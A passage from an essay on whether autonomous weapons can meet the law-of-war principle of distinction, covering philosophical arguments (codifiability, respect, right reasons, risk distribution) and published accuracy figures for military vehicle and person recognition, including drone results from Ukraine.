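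A programmer could deal with the Hague rule by adding its accepted interpretation to the code. The vehicles are harder to deal with because the right decision about a particular car may depend on who is in it, what they have just loaded and what fighters in that district did last week. Any list of relevant facts would probably be incomplete.

Suchman sometimes sets a standard that soldiers can't meet. She quotes a definition of situational awareness that includes political, cultural, economic and demographic factors, and few riflemen understand all of those. She also says her argument rests on evidence, not principle, so it could become outdated, although she uses words like "cannot" that suggest a more permanent limit. She excludes defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from unmanned devices, so her objection doesn't apply to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. For weapons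 that attack people, she puts the burden of proof on those who want to build them, which seems right given the harm a mistake could do.

### Why the shepherd fired

Whether someone is directly participating in hostilities depends heavily on their purpose. Suppose the weapon's sensors establish beyond doubt that the shepherd has fired his rifle towards some soldiers. He may have been joining an ambush, shooting at a wolf, or shooting at soldiers who were robbing his house. The Red Cross published guidance in 2009 under which an act counts as direct participation only if it is specifically designed to harm one side in support of the other. Only the ambush would qualify. The guidance isn't binding, and some military lawyers reject parts of it, but any plausible reading of the rule would have to treat shooting at a wolf differently from joining an ambush.

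Context can also make an innocent-looking act hostile. A man on a ridge with a telephone may be calling his wife or directing mortar fire.

In 2012 the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello argued that civilian surroundings are much harder for robots because a robot there often has to attribute beliefs and intentions to people to work out who is fighting. If everyone present is a combatant, the robot doesn't need to understand what people are thinking.

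The law requires less than mind-reading. Under the Red Cross guidance, whether someone is taking part in hostilities depends on what the act is designed to do and largely not on private motives, so a villager who joins an ambush for money is taking part as much as one who believes in the cause. People also infer purposes from outward evidence, such as what a man did before he fired and what lay in his line of fire. A program could in principle make the same inferences without having any intentions of its own.

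The machine would still need the evidence and a lot of general knowledge, including the facts that shepherds shoot at wolves, that wedding guests in some places fire into the air, and that a boy may pick up a dead man's rifle out of curiosity. Each of these is easy to write down once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can list every innocent reason for firing a gun near soldiers.

### Whether moral judgement can be written down

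The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a more general argument in 2015. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove. The blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their reasoning as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, which here means that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
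2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgement.

They argue mainly for the second premise. They draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that good moral judgement responds to the particular case and doesn't depend on general principles. One reason particularists give is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. For example, a man walking towards soldiers may be a threat if he is hiding something under his coat, but if his hands are up, his approach is part of his surrender.

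Some philosophers who are not particularists also accept the premise. They believe in moral principles but think that people need judgement to apply them. A principle that forbids attacks on the defenceless doesn't settle whether a particular man is defenceless, and if we add a rule to settle that, we need judgement to apply that rule too.

Purves and his colleagues leave open whether moral judgement instead requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or an ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed robot could have none of these, and cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

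In reply to arguments of this sort, Moor says that people make ethical decisions without an algorithm. If so, the lack of an algorithm doesn't show that a machine can't make them, and perhaps a machine could use a procedure similar to ours.

This reply helps show that the first premise has two readings. Every program consists of step-by-step instructions, so in that sense a machine's judgement would have to be codifiable. But the instructions need not be moral principles. A chess program plays well by searching and estimating, without a list of principles that picks out the best move in every position. If "codifiable" means "reducible to an exhaustive list of moral principles", as the second premise needs, the first premise looks false. If it means only "something a program could do", McDowell and Dancy have given no reason to accept the second premise, because they were arguing against the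 list of principles.

Dreyfus could still be right that no program will ever have the necessary tacit knowledge, but that is a prediction about machines and does not follow from anything about ethics. Philosophical Disquisitions considers such predictions unsafe because claims about what AI can never do tend to fail. It suggests that engineers might avoid the problem by using machine learning or copying how the human brain works. Moor's reply, however, shows only that a machine might judge as we do, and nobody understands how people judge well enough to write the procedure down.

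The argument also covers less of the rule of distinction than it may seem to. McDowell was describing a virtuous person's whole outlook, whereas the law covers a small part of morality and is deliberately more rule-like. "Do not shoot someone who has clearly surrendered and is doing nothing hostile" has few exceptions, if any. Purves and his colleagues themselves distinguish factual mistakes from moral mistakes and from mistakes in carrying out a decision. A weapon that takes the shepherd for a soldier has made a factual mistake, and they concede that machines might make fewer of those than people do. They then argue instead that whoever kills should act for the right reasons, which is a different objection.

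### Learning without a definition

Machine learning seems to offer a way around the missing definition of "civilian" by using examples instead. Engineers collect thousands of images or videos, ask people to label each one "lawful target" or "protected", and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Children learn the word "chair" in much the same way, and few adults could define it.

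The network learns whatever the labels contain, though, and this causes a problem when the labellers disagree. Suppose that a share $q$ of them would label a certain case "lawful target", and that the network gives the case a score $f$ between 0 and 1. A common training method penalises the network, on average, by

$$L(f) = -q \log f - (1-q)\log(1-f)$$

The penalty is lowest when $f = q$, so the ideal score is just the proportion of labellers who would call the case a lawful target.

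Lawyers disagree about whether a civilian who drives an ammunition truck is a lawful target. If six out of ten military lawyers say he is, a well-trained network should score him at about 0.6. The network might give the same score to a man seen through smoke, but there the 0.6 would reflect uncertainty about the facts. A closer look could help with the man in the smoke but not with the driver, because all ten lawyers already know exactly what the driver is doing.

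Engineers can remove the disagreement by keeping only the majority's answer. The driver is then labelled a lawful target in the training data, and the network learns to score him close to 1. With a certainty threshold of 0.9, the weapon would attack him, though it would hold its fire if the labels had preserved the disagreement. Whoever prepared the data would have settled a disputed point of law, perhaps without noticing.

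An army could avoid this by telling its labellers which view of the law to take. Such instructions would be sensible, but they would supply at least part of the definition that the network was supposed to make unnecessary. Labellers who all came from the same army might also agree without such instructions and still be wrong.

Another problem is that correct labels add no information to the video itself. Even if investigators later found out who every armed man in the training videos was, a network could not distinguish a shepherd from a fighter who looked the same on video. It could only learn how common each is among men who look like that. Suchman makes the related point that learning algorithms depend on data in a specified format, whereas a person can draw on almost any kind of information. Engineers could add other data, such as records of a man's movements, but Suchman cites the American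 "signature strikes", in which analysts used patterns of behaviour to select people to kill, as a practice discredited by the unreliability of stereotypes.

Schieman accepts that if a learned system complied with the laws of war without representing them, everyone might be considerably better off than with human soldiers, but he worries that training would teach it only something that closely resembles the law. The law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians without exception, while the network might learn to avoid attacking them only in circumstances like those in its training data. Its behavior could match the law in every test and then depart from it in an unfamiliar situation, and because the network is opaque, nobody could find the difference by inspecting it.

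This is a reason to be cautious about any weapon that relies on machine learning, but it doesn't show that such a weapon would do worse than one with coded rules. The perception software that feeds Arkin's governor could fail in the same village. Soldiers who know the rule can also misjudge an unfamiliar place.

### A choice that no program can always get right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, try to prove a limit that no amount of training could remove. They imagine a woman who once tried to send a runaway trolley into a group of workers. She says she has reformed, and she hands over the complete source code of software she has built to control the railway switch. A robot must release her if the software will never send a train onto a track that is closed for repairs, and keep her in custody if any input would make it do so. No program can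 make the right choice for every piece of software she might have written, even though one choice is clearly right, the robot has all the information, and nothing is left to chance.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose some program $H$ could always determine this correctly. Then we could write another program, $D$, that takes the code of any program $B$ and uses $H$ to check whether $B$ would stop if given its own code as input. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ runs for ever, and if $H$ outputs no, $D$ stops. Now suppose $D$ is run on its own code. If $D$ stops, $H$ must have output no, and if $D$ runs for ever, $H$ must have output yes. Either way $H$ is wrong, so no such program can exist.

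To connect this with the railway, take any program $B$ and any input $y$. The engineer could write switch software $S$ that runs $B$ on $y$ in the background and sends a train onto the closed track if $B$ ever stops. Then

$$S \text{ is dangerous} \iff B \text{ stops on } y$$

A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This kind of proof is called a reduction. It shows that solving one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable.

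The result holds even if the engineer promises that her software always responds quickly. She could have it run $B$ for one step for each symbol in the incoming signal, and misdirect the train if $B$ has stopped by then. Each run would be short, but the robot would have to rule out danger for infinitely many possible signals.

The mathematics is sound but has little bearing on the man on the hill. The theorem rules out a method that is right about *every* possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs anyone would write. A camera can also produce only a finite number of different images, so in principle a table could give an answer for each, though it would be absurdly large. Sorting the images is therefore computable. The difficulty is that the same image could show a shepherd or a fighter, so nobody would know which answer to put in the table.

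The robot could also choose which mistakes to risk. If it released the engineer only when it could prove her software safe, it would never endanger the workers, but it would sometimes detain an innocent engineer. A weapon that held its fire whenever it was unsure would make a similar choice, which the legal presumption in favour of civilians already supports.

Englert and colleagues admit that their case is artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. Two of their simpler examples are closer to war. In one, a bystander who doesn't know that rust has jammed the switch shoots the woman as she pulls at it. In the other, he shoots her just as she is deciding to let the trolley pass. Englert and colleagues say that a person and a robot would be equally helpless in these cases, because the necessary information is missing or the future is not yet determined. Someone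 who shoots a fighter who is about to lay down his rifle is in much the same position.

The theorem is more relevant to inspecting a weapon's own software. Englert and colleagues mention military equipment with components from a single foreign company, and no general method could find every harmful instruction hidden in the components' code. Engineers can still check particular programs, especially simple ones, as the researchers who verified ETHAN did.

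### Which principle to encode

The rule discussed so far is the legal one. Revisionists such as the philosopher Jeff McMahan think that the moral principle differs from it. In his view, a person becomes morally liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat to others, and wearing a uniform is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Some civilians may therefore be liable, while soldiers who resist an invasion are not. McMahan's example of such civilians is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who in 1954 helped persuade the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala.

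This kind of liability has no visible sign, so a camera that could recognise every uniform would be little help in detecting it. Two soldiers in the same trench and the same uniform may differ in liability, at least in degree, if one volunteered for a war he knew to be unjust and the other is a conscript whose government lied to him. The United Fruit executives would have looked like other businessmen.

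Part of McMahan's principle is easy to code: whether an army is fighting for a just cause. The answer is mostly the same for all its soldiers, so a commander could enter it before launch. But this would be useless, because nearly every commander would enter that his own side was in the right.

Human soldiers can't see moral liability either, so this objection doesn't apply only to machines. McMahan thinks the law of war should go on treating soldiers on both sides alike rather than be rewritten to match his account of morality, partly because both sides usually believe their cause is just. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, remark that critics have found it hard to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. On McMahan's account, killing a soldier who is defending his country is wrong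 whether a machine or a person does it.

An engineer who agreed with McMahan would therefore still have good reason to encode the legal rule. But McMahan also thinks that soldiers should ask whether their war is just and sometimes refuse to fight. A weapon that only followed the legal rule would do neither, so someone would have to ask whether the war is just before switching it on.

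## The view that only a full moral agent can discriminate

McMahan leaves it to people to ask whether a war is just. Some philosophers and lawyers would also have people make every decision about whom to kill, however good machines become at recognising targets. Suppose the weapon watching the village kills only soldiers and always spares the shepherd, the surrendering fighter and the wounded man. On this view it still doesn't discriminate in the moral sense, because discriminating is something an agent does for reasons, and the weapon has none.

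Replacing an implicit ethical agent with an explicit one wouldn't help. A governor that stores Article 41 can block a shot at a man with raised hands, but it doesn't understand why his surrender matters. Only a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, with consciousness, intentionality and free will, could understand that. The claim is about the moral principle, not the legal rule, since a soldier who hates the enemy complies with the rule as long as he attacks only lawful targets.

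### Respect for the person in the sights

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the best-known version of the argument. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he concedes that existing criticisms fail to show that autonomous weapons are inherently incapable of discrimination. He expects them to be unfit for fighting infantry or insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future, but thinks that in a defined area they might reliably recognise warships, tanks and aircraft, perhaps better than people do. He therefore needs an objection that holds even when a weapon discriminates well. He limits this objection to weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people can't be sure what they will attack and why, so it doesn't apply to the ship's gun.

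Sparrow takes his starting point from Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even in war, anyone who intentionally harms a person must treat him as a person and not just as part of the situation.
2. An attacker can do this, and still kill, if he considers whether his target has the features that make someone liable to attack. By allowing that the target might have a right to be spared, he acknowledges the target's humanity.
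3. Only a moral agent can acknowledge someone in this way.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person to attack, the weapon does the killing, and no moral agent decides whether that person should live or die.
5. The killing therefore lacks the respect on which the principle of discrimination rests, even if the person was a lawful target.

Coded rules don't solve this problem. Sparrow argues that rules might separate murder from other killing but can't capture why murder is a great evil, which depends on how our response to murder relates to our other moral and emotional responses. Arkin could agree, because he claims only that his governor would make a robot comply with the rules.

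Sparrow himself doubts step 4. We could equally see the weapon as a tool that an officer uses to kill, so that the relation that matters is between the officer and the people he intends to kill. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who lays a mine can't know who it will kill either, because it isn't yet settled who will step on it. Sparrow replies that the more people praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits its user's intentions. But he accepts that at least some of the weapons now in development will probably have no agency.

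Sparrow therefore adds an argument that works even if the weapon is only a tool. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the disrespect it expresses. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks that, by our present conventions, sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. His evidence is an American opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea, but that hostility could have other causes, such as a fear that robots will shoot the wrong people.

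Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, expect the revulsion at killer robots to fade. They compare the robots to self-checkout machines, which shoppers at first avoided, and to artillery, which hardly anyone now regards as a disrespectful way to kill. Sparrow concedes in a note that his argument would no longer hold if people got used to robots that kill, but he suspects that their outrage will grow. He supports a ban partly because a treaty could help preserve the convention.

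Neither forecast is much use to someone who holds that *only* a full moral agent can discriminate. If respect depends on convention, a society could come to accept killing by machines with no inner life, or reject it from a fully conscious robot.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, add to their argument about codifiability a second one that would apply even if machines made moral decisions as well as people do. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group, but who attacks only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who follows all the rules but gives moral considerations no weight. Both men distinguish lawful from unlawful targets perfectly, but most of us would still be uneasy about sending them to war.

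Purves and colleagues explain the unease about autonomous weapons by saying that whoever kills in war should do so for the right reasons, an idea they trace to Augustine. They argue that a machine can't do this because it can't take anything as a reason. On one account, taking something as a reason means having a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of an act. On another, it means that the consideration strikes you as important when you think about the act. They hold that a machine can do neither, so it resembles a sociopathic soldier more than a racist one. They add that some sociopaths will always get into an army, but that this is different from a policy of recruiting many of them.

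Our unease about the sociopath may instead come from distrust, since a man with no moral feeling could stop following the rules once it suited him. If we were certain he never would, I suspect many people would still prefer another soldier, but less strongly, and would struggle to say how he had wronged the enemy soldiers he shot.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion, that the machine is preferable to real soldiers, who are likely to act for the right reasons but sometimes act from hatred or revenge. A machine can't act for right or wrong reasons, so only an idealised army would be better. This is a fair reply to the racist's case but is less effective against the sociopath's, where the complaint is that a reason is missing.

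Purves and colleagues call their objection a strong reason against using such weapons. It always applies, but other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their conclusion is therefore more moderate than the claim that a machine acting without reasons can never satisfy the principle.

### Deciding in advance

Other critics object to when the decision is made. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to government experts in Geneva, Lieblich (2016) presented an argument he had developed with fellow lawyer Eyal Benvenisti. He says that most modern wars are fought between a powerful state and an armed group in poorly governed territory. He argues that the state is then exercising power over individuals and should follow the principles of administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers.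 Under these principles, officials must consider each case on its own facts and may not commit beforehand to a rule that prevents them from doing so.

Lieblich connects this duty with Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He takes that phrase to mean that someone must exercise discretion until the last moment before firing. An autonomous weapon can't, because it lacks metacognition, the ability to think about its own thinking, and its programmers have already fixed how it will respond. This fails to respect the individual, whose case nobody considers, and Lieblich thinks it will also produce worse decisions in the long run because war is so complicated.

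A defender of autonomous weapons could say that the commander exercises discretion when he deploys the weapon. Lieblich answers that if the commander can't predict what the weapon will do, he hasn't decided about the people it kills, and if he can predict it exactly, the weapon must be too simple to meet the law's complex standards. The second claim seems wrong for a simple, predictable missile that attacks one type of naval radar on an empty sea, which is probably lawful. Lieblich replies that such empty settings are rare today. He adds that an attacker may owe individual consideration even to enemy soldiers, because the usual moral justification for killing them is that they pose a threat.

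Administrative law may also be less strict than his argument requires. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, one of the cases he cites, a ministry had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, allowing an authority to follow a fixed policy as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. That condition is the main difficulty for an autonomous weapon, because a man it is targeting can't tell it anything its designers didn't prepare it to detect.

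### The commander's reasons

The most common reply to Sparrow and to Purves and colleagues is that when an autonomous weapon kills, the person who sent it does have reasons. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), says that the robots of the near future will inherit their principles and goals from us rather than choose their own.

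Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, divides the decision to kill in two. A programmer who sets a weapon to attack enemy soldiers makes the macro-choice to kill soldiers, and the machine makes only the micro-choice to kill this soldier rather than the one next to him. Leveringhaus compares this with a mortar crew firing at an enemy position. In both cases, a particular soldier dies because he is a soldier and is in the wrong place.

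This comparison works only if the commander has a reason to kill everyone the weapon kills. He wants to kill enemy soldiers, but the weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile. If it shoots the shepherd, it kills a man he had no reason to kill. The reply therefore works best for a weapon that never misclassifies anyone, which is the weapon that Sparrow, like Purves and colleagues, has to show is objectionable.

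Critics can still object that a mortar crew knows what it is to risk death and the machine doesn't. Leveringhaus thinks this matters only on an "agent-centric" view of killing, on which the morality of an attack depends on the state of mind of the person who carries it out. On a "target-centric" view, it depends on whether the person attacked was liable to attack, so the machine's lack of understanding doesn't wrong him. Much of the dispute depends on which view one accepts. The principle of discrimination, as people usually state it, is about who may be attacked, which favours the target-centric view, but Nagel's explanation of why it binds us is partly about the attacker's attitude.

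Moor doubts that a machine needs consciousness or free will to make good decisions, but this is a weaker reply to Purves and colleagues. They can grant that the decisions are good, because they object to how the machine reaches them.

### A fair distribution of risk

For Simpson and Müller, the crucial moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, so the authorities set a "tolerance level", the reliability that the bridge must achieve. Simpson and Müller want a similar standard for how reliably weapons must attack only combatants.

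Simpson and Müller's main worry is that a country with robots could protect its own soldiers by shifting risk onto the other side's civilians. They compare four policies for a population of 20 million in which everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger. The philosopher James Lenman devised two of these, policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add the other two.

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
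| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than before so that others can be safer. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, but it has no equivalent for robots, because a robot removes the danger to the soldier it replaces and can't remove all the danger to civilians.

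Simpson and Müller conclude that killer robots can be fair in the way that G is. Let $r_1$ be the risk of unjust death that civilians face from an all-human force, and $r_2$ the risk they face from a force that includes robots. Then the robots must satisfy two conditions:

- $r_2 < r_1$;
- $r_2$ is as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller accept that if both conditions hold and everyone has built and used the robots properly, some civilians may still die by mistake without anyone being to blame. They find it hard to say whether $r_2$ will be lower than $r_1$ in general, but they expect some killer robots to meet both conditions. One of their examples is a robot that patrols a border and attacks only armoured vehicles and artillery, which tend to have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

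They compare the robots with a dam that might burst but makes a valley safer from floods. But the army that offers villagers a lower risk from robots is also the source of the higher risk from soldiers, whereas the people who build a dam didn't cause the floods. Sparrow makes a similar point about the claim that civilians would consent to autonomous weapons. He says their consent amounts to accepting one threat because the same army would otherwise make a worse one. This is less troubling if the war is just and the army has to fight it, but then the argument for the robots depends partly on the justice of the war.

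The risk argument also applies only to civilians. A soldier whom the weapon correctly identifies gains nothing from a low $r_2$, and Sparrow thinks using the weapon disrespects him too. Simpson and Müller's only reply for his case is their prediction that people will get used to robots.

### Mines, artillery and conscripts

If these objections also ruled out weapons and soldiers that most people accept, that would be some reason to doubt them. Skerker and colleagues apply this test to the moral concerns about autonomous weapons by asking whether they differ from concerns about long-distance weapons that people guide.

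Mines are the easiest case for the critics, because many people already object to them. Lieblich accepts that his argument counts against mines, and suggests that they may be indiscriminate because they bind discretion in advance. He thinks autonomous weapons could be worse in one respect, because a commander who knows that a mine has no discretion will be careful where he lays it, but he may trust a sophisticated weapon to use discretion that it doesn't have.

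The right-reasons argument gives an odder result. Purves and colleagues concede that their objection applies to a "smart" landmine that could tell soldiers from children, but not to an ordinary mine, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They say that its better discrimination would count in its favour and might outweigh the objection, but it is still strange that the ability to spare children should open a mine to a new moral objection.

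Artillery is a harder case for Lieblich, since nobody can exercise discretion over a shell in flight. He answers that the flight is so short that circumstances are very unlikely to change, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for a long time. That is sensible, but it makes his objection partly one about duration. If a weapon picked its target and struck within thirty seconds of launch, circumstances would have about as little time to change as they do during a shell's flight. Lieblich would then have to object that the commander had not chosen the target, rather than that circumstances might have changed.

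A frightened conscript who fires at every enemy uniform without thinking about the person wearing it seems to fail both Nagel's test and the right-reasons test. Critics could reply that he has the *capacity* to see his target as a person. This saves him from the objection, but it isn't obvious how the man he shoots benefits from a capacity the conscript doesn't use.

Leveringhaus offers the best answer I know of. A soldier can refuse to fire, and soldiers often have, even under orders, out of pity or mercy. A weapon that has selected its target will carry out its programming. Sending the machine doesn't violate the enemy soldier's rights, because he has no right to mercy, but he does lose a chance of receiving it. Leveringhaus admits that modern weapons had already reduced that chance. NATO's pilots over Kosovo bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, though each still had to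 decide to release the bomb. He also admits that saving enough lives could justify the loss. His argument therefore sets a higher standard for autonomous weapons but doesn't show that they can never meet it.

### Whether Moor's weaker agents are agents

All of this assumes that we can sensibly call some machines lesser ethical agents. Moor considered two claims that would draw a sharp line between such machines and people. One is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, and the other is that no machine could have the features a full agent needs. Moor rejected both. Wandmacher rejects only the second, and thinks that there could be moral machines but that they would have to be full moral agents. On this view, a machine that only models moral behaviour, or that people can use in morally significant ways, is not an ethical agent of any kind.

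Moor defended his weaker categories largely by arguing that they draw attention to the ethical side of machines such as cockpit alarms. That shows the categories are useful, but not that the things in them are agents. Brey (2014) offers a way to study the ethical side of such machines without calling them agents. He calls anything with moral implications in a network of people and objects a "moral factor", and studies how artefacts play that role.

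If Wandmacher's objection is right, Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit agents would only be a distinction between designs. An engineer would still care whether a weapon spares ambulances because its sensor can't detect them or because its software contains a rule about them. But neither weapon would act *from* the principle of discrimination, so Moor's shortest way of telling the two kinds apart would fail. It would also be hard to keep Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' idea that an explicit agent can make a wrong choice, as opposed to having a defect. If a weapon that isn't an agent fires at an ambulance, either the weapon is defective or somebody has misused it.

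A machine that learned from criticism might seem to fall between full moral agents and other machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes mistake noncombatants for combatants, and would be more useful if they could interpret people's blame and respond to it. Such a robot would be closer to a soldier than Arkin's governor is. Wandmacher could reply that the robot still only models a response to blame, which would leave open what more a real response requires.

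His view also causes trouble for Sparrow. The version of the respect argument that doesn't depend on convention works only if the weapon, rather than the officer who launched it, is the killer. If the weapon is not an agent, the officer is still the killer, and the question is whether he can respect people he will never see. The same question already applied to the officer who launched the cruise missile.

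## Can machines recognise who may be attacked?

An officer who launches a weapon at people he will never see depends on its sensors to tell them apart. The first three positions depend on those sensors too. Arkin's governor acts on labels that other software supplies, Wood expects commanders to know what a weapon recognises well and badly, and Sharkey thinks machines can't recognise enough. Public tests can settle part of this dispute. But "recognition" covers at least four tasks, and there is less evidence on each than on the one before: telling one type of vehicle from another, finding a person, seeing that he is holding a weapon, and working out whether the law allows anyone to attack him.

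### Vehicles

In 2012 Sharkey thought machines might achieve "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances within fifty years. About thirteen years later, machines could do this with military vehicles in clear photographs. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research institute TNO tested neural networks on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, including five kinds of tank, for *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. The best network named the right type in 88.5% of the clear images, although nobody had trained it specifically for the task.

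They then covered part of each picture with grey shapes to imitate obstacles and weather. One network lost about 22 percentage points of accuracy when broad bars hid about 80% of the picture, and 60 points when fine streaks of rain hid the same area.

Extra training improved accuracy much more on clear images than in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues trained the final layer of another network on examples of the vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. They measure robustness by dividing a network's average accuracy across all levels of snow by its accuracy on clear images, and this ratio fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the ratio by the accuracy on clear images gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after it. An army that tested the network only in good weather would see a gain of 32 points and could not tell that accuracy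 in snow had barely improved.

Real camouflage has a similar effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. They also tried adding training pictures in which an image generator had painted camouflage onto the vehicles. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds each vehicle, locates it and names its type. A perfect score is 100, but the score is not a percentage of correct answers.

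| Test pictures | Trained on plain vehicles | Trained with added synthetic camouflage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

The synthetic pictures recovered much of the loss for foliage and netting, but they made results worse for multi-spectral covers, which the image generator could not draw convincingly until the team trained it on real examples. Most of the test pictures are close-ups taken from the ground, so a drone would usually have a harder view.

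Results from combat footage vary even more. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran an off-the-shelf classifier on 289 images of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They attribute the difference to video quality, and they were not trying to build the best possible classifier. But a commander who had tested it on only one of the videos could have badly misjudged its accuracy on the others.

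Many of these errors would be legally harmless, because a weapon that mistakes an enemy howitzer for an enemy tank still hits a military objective. But all three test sets contain only military vehicles, so the figures don't measure how often a network would mistake a farmer's lorry for an army truck. Alblas and colleagues also had film from trials in France and Norway that included civilian vehicles, but they measured the classifier's accuracy only on the Ukrainian footage.

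An enemy will also try to deceive the software. Van Woerden and colleagues note that earlier studies found large drops in performance when someone altered images specifically to mislead such networks. Tests with random snow provide little evidence about that danger, because the snow isn't designed to exploit the software's weak points.

### People and what they are carrying

Body heat helps machines detect people. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, a 2026 proof of concept, notes that people often stand out strongly from a natural background in thermal images, especially in poor light. In *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 150 papers on detecting people from the air, identifying them, and recognising the same person again. But knowing who a person is would settle their status only if the army had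 a list of the enemy's members.

Thermal detectors can be sensitive to a change of camera. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026) tested detectors on drones, not people. A detector trained on images from one make of camera scored 0.614 out of 1 on images from a second make, close to the 0.625 scored by a detector trained for the second make. A detector trained on the second make scored only 0.459 on the first, against 0.690 for a detector trained for the first. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the detectors' scores on their own cameras.

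Bad weather mainly makes detectors miss things. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared identical computer-generated scenes with and without bad weather, again with drones as the targets. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while false detections were a much smaller problem. A weapon won't attack a man it fails to detect, but if it fails to detect the family beside a truck or the white flag above a trench, it will attack when it should have held back.

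A weapon in someone's hands is smaller than the person and easier to hide. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, suggests that a machine could combine two sensors and classify as an enemy soldier any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work on a front line that civilians have left. Near the village, it would classify the soldier, the shepherd and the wounded man as enemy soldiers, and probably also the fighter who had just laid his rifle at his feet.

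Companies sell software to detect guns in security-camera footage, but a camera above a shop door is fixed and close to its subject. Public error rates for telling a rifle from a hoe at a drone's attack distance are hard to find. Wood's example of a drone that mistakes brooms for rifles is hypothetical.

Some evidence suggests that machines can recognise what people are doing. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, describe a system that uses drone video to help medics decide which casualties need them first. It classified people's actions correctly in 85.7% of cases. Sharkey's claim that sensors could identify something as human but "not tell us much else" is therefore out of date. Still, about one error in seven is a high rate for a weapon, and the system's designers built it to find people who need help, not to choose targets.

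### What the Ukrainian figures measure

The most widely quoted numbers about AI-guided weapons come from the war in Ukraine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to the report, small attack drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time under manual control and 70–80% of the time when software steers the final approach. The software does better mainly because it needs neither a skilled pilot nor a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

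These estimates come from people who make and use the drones, and the manual hit rate is uncertain. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who in 2024 put it at 30–50% and predicted 80% with AI. Depending on the figures used, the software makes a drone from less than twice to eight times as likely to hit. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting an analyst's findings, gives a factor of three or four.

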